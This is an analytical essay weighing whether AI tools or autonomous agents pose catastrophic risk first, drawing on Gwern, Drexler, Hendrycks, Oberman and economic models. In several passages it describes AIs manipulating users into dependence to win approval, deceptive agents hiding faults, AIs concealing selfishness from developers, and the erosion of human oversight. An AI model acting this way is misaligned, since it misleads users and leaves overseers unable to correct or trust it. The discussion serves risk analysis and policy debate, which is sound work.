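Carlsmith looks for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness in the AI system itself, but a person could supply the planning and the awareness:

1. An AI can be better than any human at hacking, persuasion or military strategy without pursuing anything of its own.
2. Its user can supply the goal, the long-term plan and the judgment about when to act and when to hide.
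3. Together they can permanently overpower everyone else.
4. Developers reach this level of capability before they build agents that could do the same alone.

Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had no aims and no understanding of politics. People spent years gathering intelligence and planning the operation. An intelligence agency could one day have an AI that does technical work of this quality against any government, and also writes propaganda and analyses strategy. Without the AI ever deciding to take power, the agency could use it to get into rivals' systems, make other institutions dependent on the agency and remove opponents. If the agency's rule became permanent, almost everyone else would lose any say in the future, which would be an existential catastrophe even if most people survived.

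The premise about timing is the hardest to defend. It was most plausible when language models gave impressive answers but couldn't complete long tasks. Models now complete week-long software tasks in METR's tests, which suggests that the gap between answering well and acting well has narrowed. Some gap may remain, because seizing power would require much longer plans and a better understanding of people than a week of programming does.

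A user who has only a tool also depends on other people. Anyone who wants to rule a country needs soldiers, officials and technicians, who can refuse orders or talk to journalists. A tool can suggest how to recruit and control them but can't replace them, while an agent could do much of their work. In the intelligence-agency example, it therefore matters whether the AI writes plans for human hackers or breaks into the systems itself. If it breaks in over many unsupervised steps, the example involves an agent serving a human's aims, not a tool.

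### Persuasion

A society might also become worse at handling dangers in general. Daniel Kokotajlo (2020), in *Persuasion Tools*, an essay that also appears on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, considers AI that changes people's minds. It could take the form of a news feed, a chatbot, or a coach that studies a conversation and tells its user what to say next. Kokotajlo labels the essay as speculation. His worry can be put in four steps:

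1. Persuasion tools improve faster than people's defences against them.
2. Ideological groups use the tools to win converts and to keep their own members loyal.
3. Beliefs become harder to change, and societies get worse at noticing and solving problems.
4. Such a society fails to prevent an existential catastrophe that it would otherwise have prevented.

An AI could learn from millions of conversations which approach works on which sort of person, whereas a human persuader meets a limited number of people and learns slowly. Even small gains in persuasiveness could matter. If everyone who hears a slogan passes it on to one other person on average, each round of listeners is the same size as the last. If a tool raises that average to 1.1, the 24th round after the first is almost ten times as large as the first.

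Groups with more money and data would have better tools, so Kokotajlo expected the world to end up with fewer and more powerful ideologies. A reader suggested that the number of ideologies might stay the same while each became harder to leave, and Kokotajlo accepted that he may have emphasised the wrong thing. Some people would use the tools on themselves to become more faithful believers.

Kokotajlo didn't expect a sudden collapse. He thought progress would probably be slow, defences would improve too, and collective judgment would get worse, but not massively. He gave a 5% chance that the problem was more important than AI alignment. The essay's subtitle asked about AI takeover "without AGI or agency", where AGI means AI with general, roughly human-level ability. He later called that phrase a mistake.

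The argument's weakest step is from poor judgment to existential catastrophe. Some people think the printing press helped cause Europe's religious wars and radio helped the totalitarian movements of the twentieth century, but humanity survived both. To cause an existential catastrophe, bad judgment has to combine with something else, such as a war, a pandemic or a misaligned agent. If an agent does the final damage, the first catastrophe still comes from an agent, even though persuasion tools made it more likely.

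Kokotajlo's partial answer is that the important date is when it becomes too late to reduce the risk, which may be well before any AI takes over. If persuasion tools left a society unable to respond to the risk, they could make a catastrophe unavoidable while its AI agents were still harmless.

### Reliance on advice

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes "gradual disempowerment", in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human work and thinking. People have some direct control through votes and purchases, and they also have influence because institutions need them. A government that relies on its citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars has a reason to keep them reasonably content, and that reason weakens if AI can do the work.

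Much of this would involve agents, since an AI usually has to act to replace a worker. A version that involves only tools goes like this:

1. People follow an AI's advice more often the longer they use it.
2. Voters, managers and officials all do so, until the advice determines most important decisions.
3. They lose the skill or the will to decide without it.
4. The loss is permanent.

Adam Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, models the growth of reliance mathematically. Let ε be the fraction of the time that a person does what the AI advises. After each round it changes as follows:

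```
new ε = (1 − δ) × ε + η × (1 − ε)
```

Here η is how strongly the latest message builds reliance, and δ is how quickly reliance fades. If η stays at 0.01 and δ is 0, a person who starts with no reliance follows the advice 14% of the time after 15 rounds and 63% after 100.

Oberman then supposes that the AI's reward is the user's approval, and that people who rely on the AI more approve of it more. In each round the AI can give its most helpful answer, or a slightly less helpful one that builds reliance but gets 0.1 less approval. In his worked example, the first reliance-building answer adds 0.01 to the reward in every later round, and each round counts 5% less than the one before. These gains total 0.097 over a 15-round session, which is less than the 0.1 lost, but 0.102 over 16 rounds, so one extra round makes building reliance the better strategy.

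In an open-ended relationship with the same numbers, the AI builds reliance until the person follows its advice about 47% of the time. If each round counts only 1% less than the one before, the AI continues until the person follows its advice about 90% of the time. A check on individual answers would miss this because no single answer has much effect. Oberman finds that an outside limit on the AI's influence would restrict how much control the person can lose, and that frequent enough resets would remove the AI's incentive to build reliance. Neither measure would undo changes that earlier advice had already caused.

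The result depends on the AI being rewarded for approval, which LawZero's predictor would not be. The model also treats a person as either obeying the advice or ignoring it, which leaves out people who learn from the advice and make a better plan of their own. It covers only one person's relationship with an AI, while disempowering humanity would require something similar to happen across whole institutions.

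There is some evidence of the early steps. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found people treating the AI as an authority and apparently following its scripts for personal decisions word for word. In the user feedback data, conversations that could disempower users became more common over time, though the reasons are uncertain. Grey and Segerie worry that people who leave financial and personal decisions to AI will lose the ability to recognise bad advice, much as satellite navigation has weakened people's sense of direction.

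The weakest premise is that people's loss of influence would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. This condition is hard for a tool to meet because people would still be carrying out every decision, and an AI that only advises can't physically stop them from changing their minds. It would have to keep enough of them compliant indefinitely, or leave them too unskilled to manage without it.

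*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that gradual disempowerment may be too subtle for anyone to detect before people have ceded their authority. It also says researchers still need a formal framework that clearly defines the process. Without one, it is hard to say what evidence would show that the process had passed the point of no return, or that it wasn't happening.

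### Disasters that humanity could survive

Most disasters that people could cause with a tool would leave survivors who could rebuild. A pandemic that killed a third of humanity would be catastrophic but not existential under Grey and Segerie's definitions if recovery remained possible. Nielsen openly uses "existential risk" as shorthand for both kinds of risk, including events that kill hundreds of millions of people, so his case is stronger for catastrophes than for extinction. A misaligned agent, unlike a pathogen, might deliberately keep working against the survivors.

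The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" hypothesis is that smaller harms from AI gradually weaken political and economic systems until some event triggers an irreversible collapse. A country might recover from a pandemic, a banking crisis or a disputed election, but not from all three within a year. If she is right, judging disasters one at a time overstates the chance of recovery. But the hypothesis applies to agents as well as tools, because both can cause the smaller harms.

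A tool could cause an unrecoverable catastrophe if it helped a small group establish a dictatorship that nobody could ever remove. This depends on whether the group could hold power permanently with an AI that only advises it, while still relying on other people to carry out its orders.

### Whether a person with a tool is already an agent

A terrorist who plans an attack with AI advice has a goal and acts on the plan. Someone who expects agents to be dangerous first could reply that the terrorist and the tool together are an agent, so the attack supports their view.

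This reply makes the claim true by definition because it counts the terrorist and the tool together as one agent. In this sense, a general with a map is also an agent, and so is anyone who has started a war. The original claim was about AI systems that act with little human approval, and grouping the tool with the terrorist doesn't make it such a system.

A terrorist using an AI tool also differs in practice from an AI agent acting on its own. Police can arrest the terrorist, and conspirators leave messages and payments that investigators can find. One person can direct only so many AI systems at once, while agents that run themselves have no such limit. Making an AI follow its user's intentions reduces the danger of misalignment but doesn't help when the user intends harm. A government that banned AI agents but left powerful tools freely available would do nothing to stop the terrorist.

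The objection that a supposed tool is really acting as an agent is stronger when the person using it contributes almost nothing. One test is to ask what would happen if that person changed their mind or were replaced. If a terrorist using an AI to plan an attack gives up the plan, the attack stops, so the human is directing the tool. But if an official approves every AI recommendation without reading it, and an equally inattentive replacement would change nothing, the AI is effectively making the decisions.

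A person who directs a tool could become like that official as they rely on it more. In Oberman's model, an AI at ε = 0 has no influence, and an AI at ε = 1 is in effect an agent acting through a human. A catastrophe caused this way could reasonably count as either a tool catastrophe or an agent catastrophe.

### How tools could make the first agents more dangerous

The danger from agents may depend on how good the available tools are. In *LLMs as a Planning Overhang*, Larks (2024) argues that if good planning and forecasting tools already exist, even a weak agent can consult them. Larks calls this a planning overhang, by analogy with a hardware overhang, in which computing power builds up before anyone has the software to exploit it. Larks notes that people might once have hoped for a period of weak AI agents, with little skill at planning and no more influence than an unimportant person,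 but existing tools could make up for that lack of skill.

In the earlier numerical example, agents became catastrophic at an ability of 60 and tools at 80. Agents lagged tools by 30, so tools reached their threshold first. If access to planning tools lowers the agents' threshold to 45, agents reach it when tools are at only 75, so agents come first. Better tools can therefore make a catastrophe caused by an agent happen sooner.

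Larks reached the uncomfortable conclusion that it might be best to speed up research on agents and slow down planning tools, so that the first agents would have less capable tools to use. One reader of *LLMs as a Planning Overhang* objected that nobody can lead the way towards dangerous AI and then expect everyone else to stop when they do. Another wanted to ban agents that maximise a goal and use scaffolded language models instead, citing cloning as a technology that civilisation has managed to hold back.

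Larks imagined the agent and the planner as separate systems. If an agent is only a scaffold around a question-answering model, it has the model's planning skill from the start, so there is less of an overhang. But progress on the model still makes both the tool and the agent more capable.

Tools can also make agents less dangerous. Drexler expects that by the time anyone can build a risky general agent, other people will have advanced services for monitoring it and less reason to want one. Whether tools help agents or people more may depend on how good the tools are. A tool that plans as well as a person greatly helps an agent that plans badly but adds less for people, who can already plan that well, while a tool that plans better than any person helps both.

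## Arguments that competition selects agents, and the case against

How long tools stay ahead of agents depends partly on how much more an agent earns than a tool built on the same model. If the difference is large, companies will turn tools into agents as soon as they can. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that companies will make this switch, because waiting for a human makes a tool slow and because a system that chooses its own data and experiments learns better than one that can't. He concludes that a world of tools is unstable, since anyone who switches to agents will outcompete those who don't.

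### Human approval as a bottleneck

Suppose an analyst spends 60 minutes on a report and a manager spends 6 minutes checking it. The company then replaces the analyst with an AI that works 100 times faster. The report now takes 0.6 minutes, but checking it still takes 6, which is 91% of the 6.6-minute total.

| Speed of the work | Work (minutes) | Check (minutes) | Total (minutes) | Share spent checking | Speed-up from dropping the check |
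|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human speed | 60 | 6 | 66 | 9% | 1.1 times |
| 10 times faster | 6 | 6 | 12 | 50% | 2 times |
| 100 times faster | 0.6 | 6 | 6.6 | 91% | 11 times |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.06 | 6 | 6.06 | 99% | 101 times |

This is an instance of Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that speeding up one part of a process can't reduce the total time below what the other parts take. Gwern applies it to high-frequency trading. If a human supervisor accounts for half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the algorithm can make the firm more than twice as fast. As the AI gets better, the firm gains more by removing the supervisor, and it may do that even if the replacement is worse in most other respects.

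The arithmetic is most convincing where delay loses money, as in trading. Elsewhere, a company can hire ten managers to check ten reports at once. Each report still takes 6.6 minutes, but the company can produce more by hiring more managers, so checking adds to its costs without limiting its output.

Whether a company keeps human checks on an AI can depend more on the AI's reliability and the size of its worst mistake than on its speed. Suppose managers earn $60 an hour and take six minutes to check a report, so each check costs $6. If one report in 200 contains a mistake that would cost the company $2,000 unless the manager caught it, the check saves $10 on average and is worth keeping however fast the AI becomes. If a better AI makes such a mistake only once in 1,000 reports, the check saves $2 and is no longer worth its cost. But if the mistake would cost $10 million, the check is worth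 keeping even at one mistake in a million reports.

People who work with these systems expect oversight to loosen in roughly this way. Nearly everyone interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) treated a human in the loop as the current default, but many expected a shift to a human "on the loop", who supervises and can step in but doesn't approve each action. One interviewee, speaking about the energy industry, wanted to start with people in the loop and remove them gradually as confidence in the system grew. Some of the companies may turn out to be more cautious than their staff predict.

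The check may also get worse with use. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing an agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Users who face one approval request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. Experienced programmers start to treat an agent's plan as an accurate account of what it will do, and to assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. The paper proposes designing agents around the overseer's needs, with deliberate pauses, staff rotation and practice that maintains skills. Its evidence also strengthens Gwern's case. If fatigue halves the number of mistakes the manager catches, the check saves $5 instead of $10, which is less than the $6 it costs.

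*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) presents a model in which the human in the loop is unstable for a further reason. People keep an advantage only in tasks whose results nobody can yet measure well, and each task becomes automatable once that changes. Automating junior work also removes the practice that turns beginners into experts who can check the AI. Loss of oversight isn't inevitable in the model, because better inspection tools could make checking faster. If a tool cut the manager's check from 6 minutes to 1, the company would have much less to gain by removing the manager.

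Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, describe the same pressure in *From AGI to ASI*. They accept that a superintelligent system could in theory answer questions without pursuing goals, and discuss such designs, including Scientist AI. But they expect the systems with the most impact to be fully autonomous, because human feedback is slow and expensive in both training and use. They assert this pressure without measuring it, and they don't compare the cost of oversight with that of the mistakes it prevents.

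### Learning from chosen data

Gwern thinks his argument about intelligence matters more than the one about speed. Suppose a chemist has 1,024 possible doses of a drug and wants to find the lowest one that kills a bacterium. Every dose below some threshold fails, and every dose at or above it works. The chemist knows that the highest dose works.

If she can choose each test after seeing the last result, she starts with dose 512. If it works, the threshold is somewhere from 1 to 512, and if it fails, the threshold is somewhere from 513 to 1,024. Each test halves the number of possibilities, and 1,024 is 2 to the tenth power, so she needs 10 tests.

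If she has to choose all the tests in advance, she needs 1,023, because only a test of dose 300 can distinguish a threshold of 300 from one of 301. The same is true of every dose except the highest. The example illustrates a result that Gwern takes from a survey by Burr Settles. On simple problems like this one, a learner that can choose its examples needs about log(1/ε) of them to get the error down to ε, instead of about 1/ε.

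But the chemist doesn't have to let an AI run the laboratory to get this benefit. A tool could recommend dose 512, wait for her to test it, and then recommend the next dose. Ten approvals at 6 minutes each take only an hour, and she still avoids 1,013 tests. She could also test 31 doses at once to divide the range into 32 blocks, and then test 31 doses within the right block. That takes 62 tests but only one decision between the two rounds. Karnofsky's tool already worked like this, since it reported what data to collect and left a person to collect it.

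Requiring human approval seriously handicaps a system that has to make millions of choices. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. It became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions that no human game contained. People could not have approved every practice move, but they didn't need to, because a bad move in practice harms no one. The finished program could still have been used as a tool that suggests moves to a human player.

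Many of Gwern's other examples concern choices inside the computer. A neural network can choose which parts of its input to focus on, a mechanism called attention, which today's chatbots use for every word they write. It can also choose how long to work on a hard question, and another program can choose the network's size and training settings. These abilities improve the system's answers without giving it any power over the outside world. So competition to build more intelligent systems might favour ones that work like agents internally, even if their owners only let them give advice. That would be worrying for the reasons Yudkowsky gave about goal-directed search, but it is different from companies giving AI systems control of their bank accounts.

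The argument is stronger for tasks in the physical world. A set of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, so a system that learned only from that set would have no example of success to learn from. It has to try its best guess, see what happens and try a better one. Data from human experts, in contrast, lacks examples of the stupidest mistakes, because experts avoid them. Programs that learned Go only from human games could respond badly to strategies so poor that no human in the data had played them.

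Gwern even doubts that Google Maps is a good example of a tool. Google presumably tests changes on users to increase their use of it. Drivers who follow its directions change the traffic, which becomes new data. He calls the result a "secret agent" that pursues traffic and advertising revenue. This stretches the word "agent", since Google's engineers are part of the loop and the program can't control anyone's car. But it suggests that commercial pressure can in practice give an advisory program an aim that nobody chose for it.

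YouTube is a clearer case, although viewers still decided what to click. It replaced a system that predicted the next video a viewer would watch with one that also accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. The work's lead author called the new system YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years.

### The proof that agents can match tools

Gwern also gives what he calls a trivial proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can choose to do nothing except communicate, so everything a tool can do is also open to an agent. If *T* is the set of things the tool can do and *A* is the set of things the agent can do, then *A* contains *T*, and

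```
best result in A ≥ best result in T
```

The proof is valid because adding options can't make the best available option worse, but an agent with more options may still choose a worse one. Gwern notes that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful, and that it must operate long enough for the gains from exploring to make up for the losses. He also accepts that agents are harder to build and can need much more computing power to train, but he expects their advantage to grow as computers get faster and tasks get harder.

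The proof is about the best attainable performance, but a company cares about what is left after costs. Suppose a tool brings in $100,000 a year and costs $20,000 to run and check, netting $80,000. An agent brings in $130,000, costs $40,000 to run and check, and has a 5% chance each year of a mistake that causes $400,000 in damages. The expected damages are $20,000 a year, so the agent nets $70,000 on average and the company should keep the tool. If engineers halve both the agent's running cost and its chance of a mistake, it nets $100,000 and the company should switch.

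The proof also compares the agent with a tool alone, but the agent's real competitor is a tool together with a person. The person may notice things that the agent would miss, so the set of things the pair can do needn't fall inside *A*. Gwern answers with the history of "advanced chess", in which people and programs play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among the program's suggestions. By around 2007, teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including clicking on the wrong square. People now contribute mainly by preparing openings.

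Chess is a favourable case for this argument because everyone agrees on what counts as winning. A program can play millions of games to learn which moves lead to a win, and the human's opinion about the goal adds nothing. In a drug trial, people have to decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit, and an AI can't settle that question just by being better at statistics.

Gwern would reply that people mostly want outcomes rather than advice. A traveller, for example, would rather arrive without driving than get good directions. He accepts that law, unusual circumstances and fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks there will always be pressure to adopt them.

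### Natural selection among AI systems

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that competition will also affect the character of AI systems. His argument starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: the members of a population differ, the differences affect how many copies each one leaves, and the copies inherit those differences. Hendrycks argues that AI systems in a competitive market meet all three. Because natural selection usually produces selfish creatures, he expects the most successful AIs to protect themselves and seek power. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich set out this argument and reply to it.

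Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticized Hendrycks for offering only verbal arguments, although biology and economics have many formal models he could have adapted. Even a very simple model helps locate the disagreement. Suppose 1% of the sales agents in use hide faults from customers. These agents sell more, so companies make 1.1 copies of each one for every copy they make of each honest agent. The ratio of deceptive to honest agents then grows by 10% each generation, and deceptive agents become a majority in the 49th.

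Now suppose developers find and remove a tenth of the deceptive agents in each generation. The ratio changes by a factor of 1.1 × 0.9, or 0.99, so the deceptive agents slowly die out. In this model they spread only if developers remove fewer than about 9% of them per generation.

Boudry and Friederich think AI developers are more like dog breeders than like nature. Breeders have produced many meek and obedient dogs by refusing to breed from the aggressive ones. Such selective breeding meets Lewontin's conditions just as well as natural selection does. Developers can also redesign a system from scratch or borrow a feature from a rival, which makes the process even less like blind evolution.

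An intelligent system might work out what its developers are selecting for and hide its selfishness. Boudry and Friederich answer that such a system would already be selfish, so this can't explain how selection made it selfish. They add that the developers would have to miss the trait over many generations while it grew. This is a good reply to Hendrycks's explanation of how AIs would become selfish, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't make a deceptive system less dangerous. They also warn that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AIs for their ability to kill. If AIs began to copy themselves without human control, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral", they agree with Hendrycks that the danger would be grave.

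The comparison with breeding gives little reason to hope that tools will win. A farmer would rather have a dog that herds the sheep than one that only shows where they are, and a company may likewise prefer an obedient agent to a tool. Boudry and Friederich's reply therefore weakens the argument that competition selects dangerous agents, but barely affects the argument that it selects agents in general.

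### Drexler's case that services are enough

Drexler disputes how much a general agent would be worth. People pay for particular services, such as a car journey, a spacecraft design or care for a patient, and no single service requires every ability an AI could have. Existing AI services can develop new ones under human guidance. Drexler calls the complete collection "comprehensive AI services". It could do anything a general agent could do, without one system having all the abilities and using them to pursue its own goal.

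Separate services also have practical advantages. Engineers can test each part, reuse the reliable ones and ask several independent systems for competing proposals. A general agent that improves itself would have to do all this work internally, where it would be much harder for people to inspect.

Many of Drexler's services would be agents in the ordinary sense. A self-driving car, for example, acts for a whole journey without asking its passenger to approve each turn. Drexler does not object to agents with stable, limited tasks, and he agrees that competition will push people to hand over decisions where speed is critical, as in missile guidance and financial trading. But he denies that competition gives people much reason to hand over strategic decisions.

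Checking adds little delay to long-term strategy, which supports Drexler's argument. If a company's directors take a week to choose a strategy that will run for two years, the delay is about 1% of the total, compared with 91% in the example of the manager and the report. An AI that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options, so the directors can get most of the benefit without giving up the choice. Even a fast response doesn't always require a fast decision about strategy. The United States, for example, has spent decades planning and revising a nuclear strategy that includes immediate retaliation. Drexler adds that senior people usually want to keep their authority, and will probably do so unless somebody forces them out.

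He suggests that in an emergency a leader could choose quickly and instinctively from a list of good options. This is the least reassuring part of the argument, because a leader who chooses in seconds from options that an AI wrote is close to the official who approves every recommendation without reading it. Tactical decisions can also add up to a strategic one. If an army's systems respond to each border incident within seconds, the country could be at war before its cabinet has met.

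Drexler thinks so many people want to build a general agent that somebody probably will, unless others actively prevent it. But he claims that powerful services will, or easily could, come first.

### Whether services would stay separate

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, published on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson treated this as a question about the size of firms. Marx and Engels expected capitalism to end with a few giant companies running everything. Most scholars now think that even unregulated firms wouldn't grow that large. A firm tends to make something itself when the work needs close coordination with its main decisions or is hard to write a contract for. Otherwise, it does better to buy it.

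By the same reasoning, AI services would merge where people can't easily specify what one service should deliver to another. Translation could stay a separate service because a customer can order a translation and judge the result, but the services needed to run a military campaign might merge because each decision depends on all the others. Hanson complains that writers on AI risk too readily assume that the history of business and software won't apply to AI. If large AI firms are dangerous, he would start by removing policies that favour size, such as taxes on exchanges between firms but not those within them.

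Hanson quotes several critics of Drexler. Rohin Shah agreed that services would probably come before a general agent, because structured systems are available sooner and need less computing power. But he expected a single agent to do better at most tasks once somebody could build it, just as systems that learned a whole task at once had overtaken hand-structured ones in computer vision and language. Peter McCluskey worried that checking each part of a cancer project might delay a cure by hours or even months. He couldn't think of a realistic case in which such a delay would create a strong incentive to use a general agent, though he found the cancer example uncomfortably close to one.

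Richard Ngo framed the objection as a dilemma in *Comments on CAIS* (Drexler's comprehensive AI services). Services become harder to make safe as they become more powerful, but weaker services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. Yet Ngo thought an AI might replace lawyers in most cases by imitating court documents, without understanding the law as people do. If AI replaced workers in many professions this way, it could transform society well before it became a dangerous adversary.

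Language models have since provided good evidence for Shah's side about learning. One general model can translate, write programs and answer medical questions, tasks that used to require separate systems. But a general learner doesn't have to become a general agent, because a company can give the same model fifty narrow jobs, each with its own instructions, permissions and stopping point. The company gets the benefit of training one model on everything without giving any running copy an open-ended goal.

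Drexler's thesis would be weaker if there were an advantage to keeping one copy in charge of many jobs for a long time. There could be one if too much information were lost whenever one service passed its work to another. In the drug trial, a single agent would remember why it had excluded a certain patient when it later adjusted the doses, while a separate dosing service would know only what somebody had written down. Better record-keeping might cost less than a general agent, but nobody can settle that by argument alone.

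### Rules against full autonomy

Buyers choose among the products that the law allows. The physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to impose binding safety standards on AI, as they do on medicines and aircraft. He argues that companies should build what he calls tool AI, not systems that nobody knows how to control. He uses the term for systems that people can control, including some that do more than give advice.

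Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, propose a narrower limit. They divide systems into five levels according to how much the AI model controls:

| Level | What the model decides |
|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next |
| Router | Which of several set paths the program follows |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs |
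| Multi-step agent | Which steps to take, in what order, and when to stop |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run |

They would permit the first four levels but not the last, where a system can write and run its own code beyond the limits that people set in advance. Below that level, developers control which functions exist and can block the dangerous ones. They cite a false alarm in 1980, when computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people averted war by comparing the report with other warning systems.

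The paper's conclusion that full autonomy has no clear benefit is stronger than its evidence. Its own analysis suggests that greater autonomy can increase both helpfulness and efficiency, and its evidence comes from research, product descriptions and surveys rather than measurements of harm at each level of autonomy. The limit would also be hard to enforce. A coding agent that runs new code in a sealed test environment complies with the limit, but would break it if the seal had a hole that nobody knew about.

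Still, a rule can change what competition rewards. If the law makes every firm carry out the 6-minute check, no firm falls behind a domestic rival by doing so. The interviews in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* cover a defence project in which national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, so the developers can't move the human from "in the loop" to "on the loop", however good the technology becomes.

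A foreign rival without such a law could do the work 11 times faster. Genewein and colleagues doubt that countries will agree on common limits, and they describe a theory in which states that adopt powerful technologies expand while states that refuse lose influence. They also think a large, visible accident could turn the public and lawmakers against further development, even where it remained technically possible and profitable. Gwern expects military promises to erode, citing the American drone programme, where the Air Force struggled to keep enough human pilots and operational pressure was leading those who remained to approve decisions without real scrutiny.

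Laws can also preserve human oversight in name only. The European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, including the ability to intervene and to override them. But it is much easier for a regulator to confirm that somebody clicked "approve" than to confirm that they understood what they were approving.

### What each side predicts

These views make different predictions about how people will use AI as it improves.

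| View | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Gwern on speed | People approve a falling share of AI actions, and firms that keep approvals lose business | Firms keep careful checks for years after the AI becomes fast and reliable, and still do well |
| Gwern on intelligence | Systems that choose their own data and experiments pull ahead of those that can't | Tools do as well when a person approves each round of experiments |
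| Hendrycks | Selfish or deceptive behaviour increases over successive generations of AI | Such behaviour becomes rarer, even in tests that the AI can't recognise |
| Boudry and Friederich | Developers who notice such behaviour withdraw or correct the system | Systems known to deceive keep their customers because they are profitable |
| Drexler | AI takes over fast, limited tasks while people keep choosing strategies | Boards and governments give AI systems open-ended goals and stop reviewing their plans |
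| Supporters of legal limits | Regulated industries keep more human control than similar unregulated ones | The work moves to countries without the rules, or approval becomes a formality |

One way to test Gwern's view against Drexler's would be to follow a company that already uses agents and see who sets the agents' goals and budgets several years later. Drexler is right about that company if its directors still choose among plans and sometimes reject the one the AI ranks highest, and Gwern is right about it if they have given the AI a profit target and read its reports afterwards. Rising sales of agents would be less informative, because both expect agents to take over limited tasks such as trading or driving.

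## Economic models of what agents would be worth

Gwern's argument about human bottlenecks gives a reason to prefer agents, but doesn't establish how much richer they would make anyone. Tobias Sytsma, an economist at the American research organisation RAND, estimated this for a whole economy in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (2025) by comparing two imaginary futures from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI only helps people work. In Agent World, AI systems can also do any job themselves, at least as well as an average person.

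### Tool World and Agent World

Both worlds produce output *Y* from capital *K* (such as machines and buildings), technology *A* and labour:

```
Tool World:    Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65
Agent World:   Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65
```

*H* is the number of human workers, *N* is the number of AI agents, and ω is the number of average workers that one agent can replace. Agents and people are perfect substitutes, so if ω is 2, a company can replace two average workers with one agent without losing output.

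The number of agents grows with the stock of computers. Society spends part of its output on computing hardware, which gets 15% cheaper each year until it costs 1% of its 2025 price. More agents produce more output, which buys more computers. The human population, by contrast, grows by less than 1% a year in both worlds. From some date between 2026 and 2030, cheaper computing also lets each unit of hardware support more agents. This is Sytsma's simple way of representing agents that help build more agents.

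Technology improves through research, which gets harder as knowledge accumulates. Tools make each human researcher 1.1 to 1.9 times as productive, while each agent in Agent World does the work of 1 to 20 human researchers.

Sytsma ran 1,000 simulations with different values for the uncertain inputs.

| | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|
| Mean yearly growth | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median yearly growth | 2.0% | 4.6% |
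| Mean GDP in 2045, relative to Tool World | 1 | 3.55 |

Tool World grew faster in about 2% of the runs, by roughly 0.1 percentage points a year. In those runs the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

The mean GDP ratio of 3.55 is much higher than the ratio in a typical run. An economy that grows at 4.6% a year for twenty years ends up (1.046/1.020)^20, or about 1.65, times as large as one that grows at 2.0%. That would still be an enormous gain, but the mean is pulled up by a few runs in which growth explodes, some of which end with an Agent World economy several orders of magnitude larger. For example, if 99 runs out of 100 had a ratio of 1.65 and the last had a ratio of 192, the mean would be 3.55.

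### How speculative the inputs are

The growth gap depends most on how many agents a given amount of computing can run. Sytsma measures computing in days of work by a processor that performs 10^15 operations a second. One agent needs between 100 (optimistic) and 100,000 (pessimistic) of these units. This range is based on an estimate of the human brain's computing power, and Sytsma calls it "highly speculative".

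The share of GDP that society invests in computing hardware and the productivity of agents in research also matter a lot. The hardware share ranges from 0.3%, close to spending on cloud services in 2024, to 10%. Sytsma rates agents' research productivity as highly speculative too. Sytsma gives the lowest grade, "pure speculation", to the date and strength of self-replication, though these explain less of the gap.

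Agent World comes out ahead in 98% of the simulations, meaning that agents are worth more than tools under nearly all the combinations of assumptions that Sytsma chose to try. This doesn't give agents a 98% chance of being worth more, because none of the simulations includes agents that are less productive than an average worker.

### Tools and agents of equal ability

The two worlds differ in capability as well as autonomy. Tool World has narrow, specialised systems, while Agent World has AI that can match people at every kind of work. In Tool World, AI raises output only by helping researchers, so the model leaves out gains such as an accountant using AI to finish twice as many accounts. Sytsma acknowledges that faster growth in Agent World is unsurprising, because the model assumes that the number of people limits growth in Tool World but not in Agent World.

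In *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, Ide and Talamàs (2023) make a fairer comparison, between an AI that can work by itself and an equally knowledgeable one that can only advise. In their model, people who get stuck on a problem at work can ask someone more knowledgeable, which uses up that person's time. The model also assumes that computing power is plentiful compared with human time.

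Ide and Talamàs prove that total output is higher with autonomous AI than with AI that can only advise, because some computing power goes unused when AI can only advise. Suppose a company has ten workers and enough computers to run 100 copies of an AI. If each worker consults one copy, the other 90 copies go unused. If the copies can take on projects themselves, all 100 can produce something.

This is better support than the RAND study for the premise that an agent is worth more than a tool of equal ability. But the model assumes that an AI that fails produces nothing, whereas a real agent that fails might delete a customer's records.

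In the model, the least knowledgeable workers earn more with an AI that only advises, since it helps them with hard problems without competing for their jobs. The most knowledgeable earn more with an autonomous AI, which can do routine work for them. The least knowledgeable workers might therefore resist autonomous AI, and a law against it could be popular even if it made the country poorer.

### The cost of failures and checks

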